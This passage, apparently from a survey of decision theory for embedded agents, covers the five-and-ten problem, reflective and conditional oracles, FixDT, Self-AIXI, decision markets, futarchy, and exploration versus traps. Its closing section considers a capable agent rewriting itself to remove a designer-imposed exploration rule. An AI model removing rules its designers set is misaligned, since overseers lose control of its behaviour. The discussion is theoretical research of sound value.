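*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that queries an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the only case in which the oracle may randomize. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle exists that answers consistently for every such program.

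This freedom makes the chicken rule useless. Suppose an agent takes the $10 note only if the oracle answers "no" when asked whether the agent's probability of taking it is greater than 0. If the probability were positive, the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time, and the agent would never take the note. So the probability is 0, and the oracle still answers "yes", which it may do because the probability is exactly at the threshold.

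Plain EDT does no better, because an agent that always takes the 5 still has no defined value for the 10. It can therefore believe the 10 is worse and keep taking the 5.

### Exploring only in the definition

Taylor noticed that this bad outcome is extremely unstable. Suppose the agent wins if it takes the 10 and loses if it takes the 5. If it takes the 10 with any positive probability ε, then

P(win | take 10) = ε/ε = 1.

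The ratio is 1 however small ε is, so its limit as ε goes to 0 is also 1, even though 0/0 is undefined. Calculus defines the slope of a curve in the same way.

Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) builds this limit into the oracle. A conditional oracle tells the agent which of two actions makes winning more likely. There are finitely many programs to ask about, so there are finitely many possible lists of answers, and a probability distribution over those lists describes how the oracle behaves. The definition of an acceptable distribution has four steps:

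1. Start with a distribution that gives every list of answers some probability. The agent acts on the answers, so it sometimes takes each note, and both conditional probabilities are well defined.
2. Work out the correct answers under that distribution. Here the 10 always wins and the 5 always loses, so the correct answer is the 10.
3. Do the same for a series of such distributions that approach some final one.
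4. Accept the final distribution only if the correct answers approach it too. (An average of several such limits also counts.)

The correct answer is the 10 at every stage, so the final oracle always recommends the 10 and the agent always takes it. Taylor proved that an acceptable distribution exists for any finite set of programs that always halt.

The finished agent never takes the 5. Exploration happens entirely in the imaginary distributions of the first three steps, which only determine what the oracle must answer. Those answers are correct because the definition refers to the world's actual program, so an agent that didn't know what the notes were worth would learn nothing from imaginary rounds.

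Taylor compared the idea to trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, in which a player's strategy must still make sense if the players occasionally slip. After publishing the post, Taylor found that the result can depend on which slips the definition includes. To handle three actions, Taylor had split the agent into two parts. Suppose the first part can take 0 or pass control to the second, which chooses between ½ and 1. The two parts should end up with 1, but they can settle on ½.

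For example, suppose that in the imaginary distributions the second part chooses 1 with probability ε, and that whenever it would do so, the first part takes 0 with probability 60%. Choosing 1 is then worth only 0.4 on average, so the second part chooses ½. As ε goes to 0, so does the probability that the first part ever takes 0, which means that in the limit the second part is responding to a threat that has no chance of being carried out. Taylor suggested letting the oracle compare more than two options at once, but considered such threats a serious problem for sequential decisions and for games between players with the same goal.

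### Choosing a self-confirming belief

In Demski's *FixDT* (2023), which draws mainly on ideas from Garrabrant and Eisenstat, the agent decides only what to believe. Its motors respond to its probabilities, so it takes an action by expecting to take it. For each probability p that the agent might assign to an event, f(p) is the probability the event would then have. The agent must choose a p for which f(p) = p, because any other p would be inaccurate once the agent adopted it. If several values qualify, it chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

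In the five-and-ten problem, let p be the probability the agent assigns to taking the 10, and suppose it takes the 10 with exactly that probability. Then f(p) = p for every p, so every such belief is self-fulfilling. The expected payoff is 5 + 5p, so the agent chooses p = 1 and takes the 10. It never divides by the probability of an action.

However, the agent has to know f, and Demski doubted that it could learn f, because it sees only what happens under the belief it has chosen. Suppose it gives equal weight to the true function and to a false one, g(p) = p/2, under which it takes the 10 half as often as it expects. The average of the two is 0.75p, which equals p only when p is 0. So the agent has to believe that it will take the 5, and it does. Both functions predicted this, so the false one loses no weight. Demski identified this as the problem that lets Garrabrant's rich trader control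 an agent's choice without risking any money.

A different motor can make the true function learnable. Suppose the hand nearly always takes the 10 when p is above 50% and nearly always takes the 5 when p is below 50%. For high values of p, the average of the two functions is about 0.5 + 0.25p, which equals p at two thirds. The agent chooses that belief and finds that it takes the 10 almost every time. The true function predicted this and the false one predicted 33%, so the true one gains weight and p rises towards 1. Demski calls such a belief attractive, because when the agent holds a nearby belief, the actual probability is even closer to the attractive one. But if the false function starts with more than two thirds of the weight, the only belief the agent can choose is that it will take the 5.

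The beliefs an agent is drawn toward can also be bad ones. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. Each week there are about 5% more runs than the network forecast, so honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, although a forecast of no runs might also have come true. The network could deliberately report 10% fewer runs, but viewers could learn to add the 10% back. Demski thought the tested promises of Oesterheld and colleagues were perhaps the best remedy for the problem of untaken actions, but had no proposal for combining them with FixDT.

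### Universal agents and the grain of truth

The most general self-predicting agents are based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, a weighting known as the Solomonoff prior. It updates these weights as it makes observations, and plans to maximize its expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so AIXI isn't one of the programs it considers. If its environment contains another AIXI, its predictions may never become accurate.

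A Bayesian learner's predictions become accurate if its prior gives some weight to the truth, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when two agents model each other. Adding the first agent's policy to the second agent's hypotheses changes the second agent's beliefs and may change its policy, which must then be added to the first agent's hypotheses, and so on. Reflective oracles avoid this regress. A universal agent that consults a reflective oracle is itself a program with a reflective oracle, so a hypothesis class of all such programs can include it.

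In 2023, Catt et al. introduced Self-AIXI, which also predicts its own behavior. It estimates the value of each action assuming it will then act as it predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Catt et al. left open whether Self-AIXI belongs to the class of policies it considers. In 2025, Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. each used reflective oracles to construct a class that contains it.

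Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it never treats its own choice as evidence about anything else. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI (2025) uses a single predictor for both. When the predictor covers only programs without an oracle, joint AIXI is again not in its own class of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter showed that in this case it fails to learn from certain sequences of actions and observations.

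### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues combine a single predictor with a class of hypotheses that includes the agent. Each hypothesis is a universe, λ, which generates the whole history of the agent's actions and percepts. (A percept is an observation together with a reward.) The agent's overall prediction, ρ, is an average of all the universes, each with its own weight w(λ). To evaluate an action a after a history h, the agent updates the weights as if it had already seen itself take a:

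w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

To evaluate an action *a*, the agent gives more weight to universes in which it was likely to take *a*, then calculates its expected reward using the new weights. This is evidential decision theory (EDT), in which the agent chooses as if its action decided which universe it lives in. Meulemans and colleagues preferred it to causal decision theory (CDT) partly because it allows new kinds of cooperation. They also note that current AI models already predict actions and observations together, and that such models don't easily support causal interventions.

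The main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player cares only about the current round. The agent assigns a probability of, say, 10% to the other player being an exact copy of itself. Otherwise, it assumes the other player's policy was drawn independently from the same pool as its own. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the agent cooperates once it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

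Suppose the players really are copies. Both start by defecting, and each round in which they make the same move is evidence that they are copies. If an eighth of the pool would defect in all of the first three rounds and a sixteenth in all of the first four, the probability that they are copies rises from 10% to 47% after three rounds and 64% after four. Both players cooperate from the fifth round on. But if at least a ninth of the pool always defects, the probability never passes 50%, and they defect forever.

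In the first case, the agent correctly predicts the result of cooperating before it has ever cooperated, by generalizing from its record of defections. Exploring agents don't generalize this way. The agent's conclusion depends on its prior, but Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses supports assigning a high probability to copies, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents. They also proved that under any Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy carries some information about its environment.

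### Actions the agent is nearly sure it won't take

The formula for updating the weights divides by ρ(a | h), the agent's probability of taking the action, so the five-and-ten problem could return if that probability were zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require ρ to give every possible history a positive probability, which they call a grain of uncertainty. Including a single universe in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this. None of their convergence theorems requires the agent itself to act at random, so it can always take the action that looks best.

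This makes the value of every action well defined, but the value can still be wrong. Suppose the agent considers two universes for the five-and-ten problem:

| Universe | Prior weight | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly | 0.9 | Always takes the 5 | 5 |
| Random | 0.1 | Takes either note with equal probability | 0, 1, 5 or 10 with equal probability |

Taking the 10 would rule out the orderly universe and leave the random one, where the average reward is 4. If the agent takes the 5, it is probably in the orderly universe, and it expects about 4.95. So it takes the 5 and receives 5. Its probability of taking the 10 falls from 5% to 0.7% after one round and about 0.01% after three, but it always values the 10 at 4. The agent has both a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth, since the orderly universe correctly describes everything that happens. It would receive 10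 if it took the 10, but it sees nothing to gain from trying, because it believes that a universe in which it takes the 10 has no pattern to discover.

Now suppose we add a third universe, in which the agent always takes the 10 and receives 10, and give it a weight of 0.1 taken from the orderly universe's weight. Given that the agent takes the 10, the third universe is twice as likely as the random universe, so the expected value of taking the 10 is (2 × 10 + 4)/3 = 8. The agent's prior alone determines which note it takes, and with this prior it takes the 10 in every round.

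### Why the equilibrium is subjective

The formula fails when the agent is certain that it will take the 5, because its probability of taking the 10 is then zero. Meulemans and colleagues handle this case much as Taylor did, by taking the limit of a sequence of beliefs that give every action a nonzero probability. Unlike Taylor's oracle, which has to be right about the world at every stage, these intermediate beliefs can be wrong about anything that doesn't happen in the limit. In the example with two universes, the beliefs give the 10 a value of 4.

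A set of policies and beliefs completed in this way is a subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict everything the agent will actually see. The beliefs don't have to be correct about actions the agent never takes, so an agent that always takes the 5 and values the 10 at 4 meets both conditions.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that agents with a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if they interact for long enough. When the agents see different things, the theorem uses a version of the equilibrium that allows for their private but correlated histories. They also proved that any set of deterministic policies can form a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs, so convergence alone does not rule out any of these policies. For example,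 an agent might never leave its room because it believes that leaving would be a disaster.

The same is true of agents that don't treat themselves as part of the world, if they have to learn the payoffs of their actions. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that mistaken beliefs about untaken actions do less harm when such agents play a repeated game, know their own payoffs and see every move. Any subjective equilibrium then leads to the same play as some Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the others' actual policies. Meulemans and colleagues found that their agents lack a similar guarantee even in these games, because an agent can also be wrong about what its choice reveals about the other players.

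Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a stricter embedded equilibrium, in which all the agents use the same distribution over possible universes to judge actions that none of them takes. A designer who knows that the agents are copies could supply a distribution in which they always act alike, and mutual cooperation would then be an equilibrium. Agents that start with identical beliefs approach an equilibrium of this kind in repeated games. But the agents are assumed to share the distribution, so they also share any mistakes it contains about untaken actions. Meulemans and colleagues avoid calling the equilibrium "objective" because judging an untaken action always requires some assumption about what else would change if it were taken.

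They conclude that agents need robust exploration to correct such beliefs. An agent with a broad prior will experiment when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting, but this often fails to overcome dogmatic priors, under which the agent expects any departure from its policy to be catastrophic.

Self-prediction can cause another mistake when an agent plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose the 5 is within reach and the 10 is two steps away. An agent that plans one step ahead, as Self-AIXI does, might predict that it would turn back after the first step. The first step then looks worthless, so the agent takes the 5 and never finds out that it would have carried on. Catt and colleagues had expected Self-AIXI to eventually choose as well as AIXI for all reasonable classes of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this by showing that for any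 fixed number of steps, there are a Solomonoff prior and an environment for which that number isn't enough. Agents that plan further ahead as they learn avoid this problem, but the agent with the orderly and random universes takes the 5 however far ahead it plans.

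## The dispute over exploration: must an action be taken to be judged?

Meulemans and colleagues concluded that self-predicting agents need robust exploration, the same remedy that the exploring agents of 2016 had started with. The people who built those agents mostly disliked it. Garrabrant defended it only as the best option available, Demski was reluctant to invoke it by 2019, and Appel wrote a polemic against it, *Musings on Exploration*.

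The case for exploration is that an action nobody takes produces no evidence, so a false claim about it can last forever, like the rich trader's claim about the $10 note. The case against it is that exploration lowers utility and can be fatal, an opponent such as the troll can punish it, and it measures the wrong thing when others predict the agent.

### Two uses of exploration

In a discussion under one of Stiennon's posts, a commenter called exploration a hack. An agent that hasn't finished thinking might still find a good argument for any of its options, and the commenter thought this natural uncertainty should be enough to make good decisions. Another commenter asked why nearly every algorithm explores in the multi-armed bandit problem, where a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines. The reply was that the gambler plays many rounds, so information from an early round is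 useful later. An agent that faces a decision only once gets no such benefit, so exploring just to make its conditional probabilities well defined is a hack.

Stiennon agreed that exploration is a hack, but regarded it as a separate issue from counterfactuals. Something has to keep the agent from becoming certain too early, and Stiennon was happy to use exploration for that for the time being. The post shows why this leaves the main problem open. Suppose an agent has accurate beliefs about its own behavior, including its occasional exploratory actions. It then makes an observation that tells it, among other things, whether it is about to explore, and it has to predict what would follow from each action. If it ignores the observation, it can condition on any action but wastes useful information. If it updates on the observation, some actions have probability zero, and conditioning on them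 again means dividing by zero.

The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether any method can keep claims about an action honest and accurate without the agent taking it. The second is when an agent that cares about the future should try an action to learn from it. Economists have theorems about the first question, and reinforcement learning theorists have theorems about the second.

### Scoring forecasts about actions nobody takes

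In a decision market, forecasters predict the outcome of each available action, and a decision maker then chooses which action to take. Only the forecasts for the chosen action can be checked against what happens. Robin Hanson proposed these markets in 1999, with refunds for bets on the other actions.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this gives a forecaster a reason to lie. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats their example. One action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25% of the time. The decision maker takes whichever the forecaster rates higher. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened, so scores are negative and the best possible score is 0. If she is honest, the decision maker takes the first action and her expected score is log 0.5 = −0.69. If she claims that the first action has only a 20% chance of success,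 the decision maker takes the second, and she expects

0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75 = −0.56.

The forecaster scores better by lying because the second action's failure is easier to predict than a fair coin toss. Othman and Sandholm proved that with a single forecaster and a decision maker who always takes the best-looking action, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this.

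*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) studies markets in which several forecasters report in turn and earn money for improving on the previous report. In its example, a manager will hire one of two developers, A or B, whichever looks more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. The last forecaster believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she says so, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the forecast for B. If she falsely reports that B is less likely than A to finish on time, the manager hires A and pays her for correcting the forecast for A.

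Chen and colleagues proved that a scoring system can make honesty strictly the best policy only if the decision maker gives every action a positive probability. Suppose the decision maker is certain not to take some action, and two forecasters disagree only about what that action would lead to. Its outcome never affects a payment, so both forecasters expect the same payment from any given report. They therefore can't each expect strictly more from their own honest report than from the other's.

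They also showed that random choice is enough, provided the decision maker divides each score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the manager hires the favorite 90% of the time and the other developer 10% of the time. Under a standard quadratic score, correcting A's forecast from 60% to 70% raises the average score by 0.02 if the manager hires A, and moving B's from 80% to 60% lowers it by 0.08 if the manager hires B.

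| Final report | Manager always hires the favorite | Manager hires the favorite 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: A 70%, B 80% | 0 | 0.1 × 0.02/0.1 = 0.02 |
| Dishonest: A 70%, B 60% | 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.02/0.9 − 0.1 × 0.08/0.1 = −0.06 |

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster no longer cares whom the manager hires. But if the manager hires the less promising developer one time in a thousand, the score on that occasion is multiplied by a thousand. As the smallest probability approaches zero, the largest possible payment grows without limit. Exploring more rarely therefore doesn't make the information cheap, and the decision maker must still be willing to take every action, however bad.

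A decision maker who only wants to know which action is best can avoid randomness. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) showed that for a broad class of preferences, including maximizing expected value, a single expert can be given good incentives to recommend the best action. In a related scheme from *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer), the expert recommends one action and forecasts only that action's outcome. The expert's pay depends on how much the decision maker values the outcome, so the decision maker has to specify those values in advance. The auction that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer use to test promises works similarly, since the winning bidder receives the reward its advice brings. None of these methods requires forecasts of what the other actions would have led to.

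These results are about incentives. A person who already knew the truth might report it without payment, but the results matter for agents built on logical inductors, which rely on traders' profits to correct their prices.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson found a way around the impossibility result for deterministic choice. At least two forecasters each predict the outcome of every action, and each receives her own score minus the average score of the others, so the payoffs always sum to zero. A predictable action raises everyone's score equally, so nobody gains by steering the decision maker towards it. Under an optimistic rule, the decision maker believes the most favorable forecast for each action and takes the action that then looks best.

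In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose two forecasters both give the better action only a 20% chance of success. The decision maker takes the worse action, and both forecasters score zero. If one of them switches to the honest forecast of 50%, the optimistic rule selects the better action. Her expected score is −0.69 against −0.92 for her rival, so she gains 0.22. If a forecaster instead overrates the worse action, giving it a 60% chance of success, the decision maker takes it and an honest rival outscores her.

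Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action and all the forecasters report honestly on that action. Among scoring rules that treat actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can guarantee this. The theorem assumes that forecasters know the true probabilities and that each responds as well as possible to the others.

Forecasters have less incentive to be honest about the other actions, because lying about them brings no gain but often no loss either. In the example, both forecasters could say that the worse action has a 10% chance of success, when the true figure is 25%. To exploit this, one of them would have to claim a chance above 50% so that the decision maker takes that action, but her claim would score worse than her rival's 10%. If both said 5%, a claim of 51% would score better than her rival's, so they could not both keep saying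 5%. Competition therefore limits errors about untaken actions but does not eliminate them.

Hudson describes another rule, under which the decision maker takes an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one, and otherwise takes the best action. A lie about any action then lets a rival profit, so in equilibrium the forecasters are honest about every action and the decision maker always takes the best one. But if the forecasters make even slight errors, they will nearly always disagree about something, and the choice will have nothing to do with what the decision maker wants.

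A decision maker can get honest forecasts about more actions in a less fragile way by choosing at random among only the actions it would be willing to take after learning the truth. The random choice has to include every action when there is one forecaster or when using Chen and colleagues' market, but zero-sum scoring allows it to leave out the catastrophic ones.

Hudson also trained small neural networks as forecasters in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the forecasters became more accurate about the actions that were actually chosen but less accurate about actions in general, because they steered the decision maker towards predictable actions. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy improved, and so did the decision maker's results. The decision maker chose randomly, with better actions more likely, so these experiments don't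 test learning under deterministic choice.

Competition makes forecasters reveal what they know about an action, but it can't supply knowledge that none of them has. For an agent that has to learn, the approach therefore depends on the assumption that the forecasters know the truth. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose one forecaster says the $10 note is worthless and another says it is good. An optimistic agent settles the disagreement by taking the $10. This tests the rich trader's claim, so the trader is no longer protected if it is wrong. But if both forecasters wrongly believe that the $10 is worthless, the agent takes the $5 and neither forecaster loses anything.

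Another approach replaces the missing outcome with a proxy. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose three mechanisms that score forecasts against proxies, so the decision maker can choose deterministically and forecasters still have a reason to be honest. The forecasts can then be no more informative about untaken actions than the proxies are.

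### Do conditional markets need random decisions?

Hanson calls government by decision markets futarchy. *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw*, a 2025 post by the blogger Dynomight, argues that these markets give the wrong quantity. For example, traders might expect a lower Tesla share price if the board fires Elon Musk, even if they think firing him would help the company, because they think a board chair who did it would probably be out to destroy him and might damage Tesla too. The conditional price then reflects what traders would learn from the decision as well as the decision's effects.

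The problem remains when the market makes the decision. In Dynomight's example, traders buy contracts on two coins, and the decision maker flips the coin whose contract has the higher price. A contract pays $1 if its coin lands heads, and buyers get a refund if the decision maker flips the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always gives the same result, and there is a 59% chance that the result is heads. If traders might learn which result B gives before the market closes, a contract on B is worth more than 60 cents. If they learn that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay $1. If they learn that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the buyer will get a refund.

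A reader ran this as a real market and announced B's true nature 24 hours before closing. Traders did bid B far above A beforehand, but by closing time the prices were right. Dynomight then devised a version in which the error can last until the end. Each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that everyone learns what coin B does. Closing and learning are equally likely to come first, so if x is the price of a contract on B before either happens,

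x = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × x),

which gives a price of about 74 cents. That costs the decision maker only one percentage point, because the coins are almost equally good. But if B had only a 45% chance of being the heads coin, the same calculation would give 62 cents, and the market would still prefer it to a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that the prices in both versions are misleading, but blamed the order of events: traders set a price, then information arrives, then the decision maker uses it to decide. Hanson had discussed this problem since 1999, and explains in *Decision Selection Bias* that it can make an estimate conditional on a decision differ from an estimate of what the decision would cause. His remedy is to let people with inside information trade and to announce the decision time just beforehand. If the time is uncertain,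 the market can offer three options at each possible moment: flip A now, flip B now, or wait. A contract on flipping B now is worth 59 cents, because nobody can learn anything more before the flip. Hanson accepts that deciding at random also works, but doesn't consider it the only solution.

Dynomight proved that no change to the payouts can solve the problem in general if the market cancels all bets whenever the final price is too low. Two traders might agree about everything that happens when the bets go ahead but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. They would expect the same payments from any contract, so they would bid the same amount despite their different beliefs. Chen and colleagues used essentially the same argument for actions with probability zero. Hanson's remedy avoids it by changing when traders learn things, so that a cancelled bet no longer gives information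 about the action.

The timing remedy seems sound for the problem it addresses, but it doesn't help when traders are wrong about something nobody has tried. A commenter on Dynomight's post suspected that a rich enough manipulator could keep a market committed to a bad option indefinitely, because bets on the better option would never settle and the manipulator would never run out of money. This is the same problem as Garrabrant's rich trader, but in a market of people. Random decisions would eventually bankrupt such a manipulator, but better timing would not.

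### When trying an action is worth the cost

Appel argues in *Musings on Exploration* that an agent should try an action that looks worse than another only if it expects the information to improve its later choices by enough to outweigh the immediate loss, and doesn't expect the action to do permanent harm. This is value-of-information exploration. It needs no separate rule, because an agent that maximizes its total expected reward over time, as AIXI does, already experiments whenever its beliefs make experimenting worthwhile.

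In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent knows that the $5 note is good and gives probability p to the $10 note being good as well. Otherwise, the $10 is worthless. The agent will face the same choice n more times after this one. If it always takes the $5, it earns 5 + 5n. If it tries the $10 once and then takes whichever note is better, it expects

10p + n × (10p + 5 × (1 − p)).

The experiment is worthwhile if this is greater than 5 + 5n, which simplifies to

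p > 1/(n + 2).

With no further rounds, trying the $10 is worthwhile only if it is more likely good than not. With 8 further rounds, a probability above 10% is enough, and with 98, one above 1% is. The agent that gave the $10 a 40% chance of being good and took the $5 forever was considering only the current round. If it had considered just one more round, it would have tried the $10, discovered that it was good and kept taking it.

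This explains why agents based on logical inductors relied on forced exploration. As Appel points out, the usual setting for these agents gives them a separate utility for each round, so they have no reason to accept a loss in one round for a gain in a later one. The calculation also agrees with the distinction between a gambler and an agent that faces a decision only once. When n is 0, information has no value, so an agent that must explore to have any estimate at all needs another reason to do so.

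The result changes if the $10 might be a trap. Suppose there is also a probability t that touching the $10 ends the agent's career, so that it earns nothing in this round or any later one. The experiment is now worthwhile only if

2p + n × (p − t) > 1.

If p is 2% and t is 1%, the agent should try the $10 if it has at least 97 further rounds. If p is 1% and t is 2%, it should never try, and trying becomes a worse bet the more rounds it has left, because a longer future increases the possible loss from a trap as well as the possible gain from good news.

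By 2021, Demski had come to prefer this kind of exploration. An agent forced to try everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world, and Demski didn't think better learning guarantees were worth that. At best, Demski hoped for a theorem that the agent explores everything except what it considers too risky. The agent would still depend on its own judgment of the risks.

### Priors that forbid the experiment

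In the last example, the agent with p = 1% and t = 2% always takes the $5, so its probabilities never change. If the $10 is good, the agent loses half its possible income forever, even though it gives the truth some probability from the beginning and updates correctly on everything it sees.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that this can happen to AIXI on a much larger scale. The weights AIXI gives to possible environments depend on the programming language used to measure how simple each one is. For any computable policy, even a foolish one, Leike and Hutter could choose a language that makes it very simple to describe an environment where any departure from the policy sends the agent to "hell", where the reward is zero forever. With this dogmatic prior, AIXI follows the policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than some small amount, and while it does so it never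 sees any evidence against hell.

Random exploration would correct the dogmatic agent, because it would learn that there is no hell the first time it disobeyed. Appel accepts that dogmatism is a real failure of AIXI and that exploration fixes it. But an agent that takes every action infinitely often is certain to fall into any real trap.

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter proved that a strong enough guarantee of learning has the same consequence, whether or not the agent explores at random. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in the long run, its expected future reward approaches the highest achievable from its current position. Suppose we demand this in every computable environment, and the agent has a button it has never pressed. In one environment the button kills it. In another, which has looked the same so far, the button brings the highest possible reward forever. If the agent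 never presses the button, it isn't asymptotically optimal in the second environment, and since it can't tell the two apart, it has to press the button in both. One harmless press isn't enough, because in other environments the button starts to work only after a thousand days, so the agent has to keep trying every action still available to it.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter concluded that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. Their theorem assumes, roughly, that the real environment doesn't already offer the agent close to the highest possible reward. Without this assumption, the agent might have nothing left to gain and so no need to experiment. An agent caught in a trap still counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

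Many theorems in reinforcement learning avoid the conflict by assuming that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Without that assumption, no agent can be sure of both finding the best action in every possible world and avoiding traps. A designer has to give up part of the first guarantee or accept the risk of traps.

### Help from outside the agent's own record

Appel thought that dogmatic fears would seldom be a problem in practice, because real traps usually leave evidence elsewhere. People can learn from small tests and models that firing a whole nuclear arsenal would be dangerous, and they might discover the physics behind a catastrophic particle collision at lower energies. A fear of one action, with no other observable consequences, requires an extra law of nature that applies only to that action, and a prior that favors simple hypotheses gives such a law little weight. A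 commenter on *Open Problems Regarding Counterfactuals* similarly suggested that people don't seem to get stuck this way because the world is regular, so someone who expects simple patterns can often judge an action without trying it. The commenter added that people do sometimes have to experiment.

If the world is regular, an agent can judge an action it hasn't taken from evidence about other things. This is an alternative to exploration, but it relies on a prior that generalizes correctly. Leike and Hutter's result shows that favoring simple hypotheses doesn't guarantee such a prior, because in some description languages the hypothesis that an untaken action leads to hell (minimal reward forever) is simple.

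Appel recommended that an agent ask a human in the early stages, when it knows little. In delegative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent lets a human choose whenever it suspects that an action might be a trap. It learns from the human's choices, asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds, and can eventually do better than the human. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proposed a related agent that defers to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They guarantee only that the agent will eventually perform about as well as the mentor. Both designs rely on someone who already has the knowledge that the agent would otherwise have to get by trying dangerous actions.

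A commenter on Appel's post doubted that evidence from elsewhere would always be enough. A hypothesis can predict everything correctly up to a critical moment and then go wrong, so no earlier evidence distinguishes it from the truth. The commenter also questioned whether avoiding all traps is a meaningful goal. Suppose action A has a 70% chance of leading to heaven and a 30% chance of leading to hell, while action B has a 50% chance of each. If the outcomes are random, A is the better choice and there is nothing to learn. If there are instead many possible worlds, each with its outcomes already fixed, every choice is a trap in some of them. The agent should choose A in either case. On this view, a designer can reasonably ask for an agent that does best according to the designer's own beliefs, but not for one that is nearly certain to survive.

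Bounded agents may still have a practical reason to act at random. Working out the exact value of information means considering every experiment, every possible result and every later decision, which quickly becomes too much to compute. The same commenter compared this with posterior sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. For a finite list of small environments, posterior sampling takes a manageable amount of time, while the exact calculation probably doesn't. Randomness here approximates sensible experimentation with less computation, but unlike with the exact calculation, the agent may act on a hypothesis under which a fatal action looks excellent.

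Appel and Demski also disagreed about whether an agent would keep a rule that forces it to explore. Appel expected a capable agent to remove the rule. AIXI estimates that its usual policy is better than the same policy with random actions added, so it would leave out the random actions if it could rewrite itself. Demski replied that an agent would keep exploring if it recognized that exploration was useful. The chicken rule is the clearest case, because a sound agent never has to act on the rule. An agent that deleted it would lose its ability to reason about the actions it doesn't take, and it might foresee this. Demski thought the same could be true of real exploration, although exploring sometimes leaves the agent worse off.
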